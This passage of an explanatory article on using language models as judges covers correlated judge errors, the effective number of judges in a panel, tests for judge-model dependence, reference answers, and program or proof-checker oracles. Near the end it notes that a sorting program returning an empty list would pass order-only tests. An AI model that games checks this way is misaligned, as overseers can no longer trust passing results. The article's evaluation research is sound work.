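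Fiedler's biology test shows the same problem with real judges. Gemma 4, which comes from the same company as Gemma 3, and Mistral Large, which comes from a different one, both put Gemma 3 about 12 points behind Qwen when it was actually ahead. Using a judge from another company is a sensible precaution against self-preference and against training on the judge's own answers, but it does not establish independence.

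Adjusting the judge's instructions has a similar limit. In a second paper titled *Judging the Judges*, unrelated to the 2024 one, Soumik tested nine ways of reducing bias in five judges. The largest bias was in favour of formatted text over plain prose. The best combination raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with the labels by 11.5 points, while the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini Pro were not statistically significant. The highest agreement by any judge was 71.0%. Reducing formatting bias is worthwhile, but it will not correct mistakes such as counting 20 integers where there are 19.

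A panel of judges can average out errors that its members make separately. If n judges have equally variable errors and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times that of one judge. The panel is therefore as precise as this many independent judges:

**Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

If the correlation ρ between judges is 0.6, close to what Hossain and colleagues measured among three leading judges, nine judges count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.6), or about 1.6, independent judges. Adding more judges cannot raise this number above 1/ρ, which is about 1.67.

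The effect on a majority vote depends on how the correlation arises. Suppose each of nine judges is wrong 20% of the time. On 60% of questions they all give the same verdict, and on the rest they err independently, so the correlation between any two judges' errors is 0.6. A majority of nine independent judges would be wrong on 2% of questions, but a majority of this panel is wrong on 12.8%. Almost all of these errors are unanimous, so the evaluator would see no disagreement to investigate.

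The effective number also does not account for the model under assessment. Panel members who often disagree may still make the same mistakes as A. If all nine judges pass the 14.4% of answers that A and the original judge get wrong in the same way, A's score keeps the whole undeserved gain. Labels can correct a panel's score just as they correct a single judge's, with the same limit.

### Testing for dependence

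An evaluator with an answer key for some questions can test whether a judge and a model err independently before relying on the judge elsewhere. In the running example, the judge fails 20% of questions and A fails 40%, so if their errors were independent, both would fail on 8%. They actually both fail on 16%. On 300 questions, that is 48 joint failures instead of 24, a difference that would almost never arise by chance. For B, the expected and actual rates are both 6%.

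This simple comparison exaggerates dependence when questions vary in difficulty, because independent models also tend to fail the same hard questions. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* corrects for difficulty as follows:

1. Measure each question's difficulty by the share of other models that fail it.
2. Estimate how likely the judge and the assessed model each are to fail a question of that difficulty.
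3. Multiply the two probabilities to get the expected rate of joint failure.
4. Average the actual joint failures minus the expected ones, giving easy questions more weight.
5. Simulate independent failures many times to find out how often chance produces an excess as large.

A second measure uses only the questions that both models get wrong. It compares how often they choose the same wrong option with how popular each wrong option is among the other models.

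Across 18 models from six families, dependence correlated moderately with lenient judging, at about 0.5 on MMLU-Pro and 0.45 on MATH-500. The link is useful as a warning, but much of the variation in leniency must have other causes. The test can't replace calibration, because an evaluator can't work out from a significant result how many points to subtract.

The researchers also used the measures to weight the judges in a panel. Each judge's weight rose with its accuracy and fell with its dependence on the other judges and on the assessed model. The weighted panel was 3.5 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote. The weighting addresses the weakness in the effective number, because a judge that resembles A counts less toward A's score.

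Because the test corrects for difficulty, it is most likely to miss errors that all the available models share. If nearly every model miscounts the integers in a range, the test classifies such questions as hard, attributes joint failures on them to difficulty, and finds no dependence. No choice or weighting of judges could remove these shared errors.

### Giving the judge a reference answer

Evaluators can also give the judge true labels as reference answers. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al.) recommends this because judges graded poorly on questions they could not answer themselves. In its experiments, a weaker judge with good references written by people agreed more closely with human graders than a stronger judge with references written by a model. Shared errors arise when the judge has to know the answer itself, and references remove much of that need.

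References also save expert work when many models are evaluated. A label applies to one answer by one model, so calibrating 20 models with 300 labels each takes 6,000 labels. An expert can write references for 1,000 questions once and reuse them for every model. References leave fewer errors to correct, but the judge may still misread or ignore a reference, so the evaluator should also label a small random sample of answers.

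Giving a judge a reference answer works best when a question has one right answer. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, varied what a judge was shown on seven public datasets and found that a reference helped on questions with a single answer. On news summaries, showing the judge the original article made its complaints more accurate, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. Good summaries of the same article can differ, and a judge may treat a harmless difference from the reference as an error.

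When a text was based on a source, showing the judge the source worked better. In one case, an assistant told a user that the passages it had found did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that saw only this answer approved it in three runs. When the same judge was also shown the passages, it identified one that gave a price per square foot.

Access to the source mattered more than the choice of judge. On a test of whether claims follow from a document, where 0.5 is chance, three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Their scores were close in both cases even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. Kumar and colleagues, who work for a company called Hosho, wrote down their predictions before the runs. Only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the standard they had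 set, so the measurements deserve more weight than the theory behind them.

### Programs and proof checkers

For some tasks, a program can supply true labels with very little compute per answer. It can run code against tests, check a puzzle solution against the rules, count the words in a reply, or verify each step of a formal proof. These checks do not use a language model's judgement, so a model's misconceptions cannot affect the labels. True labels are then plentiful, and the evaluator has little reason to estimate accuracy from a judge's verdicts.

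A reliable check is also a safer guide for revision. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise answers that had to meet explicit constraints, and a program measured the share of constraints each version met. The original answers met 84%. Feedback from a judge that had not seen the task lowered the share to 70%, and feedback from a judge that saw the user's request but not the constraints lowered it nearly as much. A correct list of the failed constraints raised the share to 90%. Telling the model to revise without feedback raised it to 87%, half the gain from the correct list.

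Such oracles check only what someone has specified formally. If the tests for a sorting program check only that its output is in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. The tests also won't detect whether a program is slow, insecure or impossible to maintain. If a judge assesses those qualities, its verdicts still need to be calibrated against true labels.

A proof checker has the same limitation. It guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the original question. Suppose someone formalises the earlier inequality problem and writes "natural number" instead of "integer". The only solutions are then 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the checker will correctly accept a proof that there are five, although the right answer to the original question is 19. If one language model formalised the question and another approved the translation,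 a misreading they shared could go undetected.
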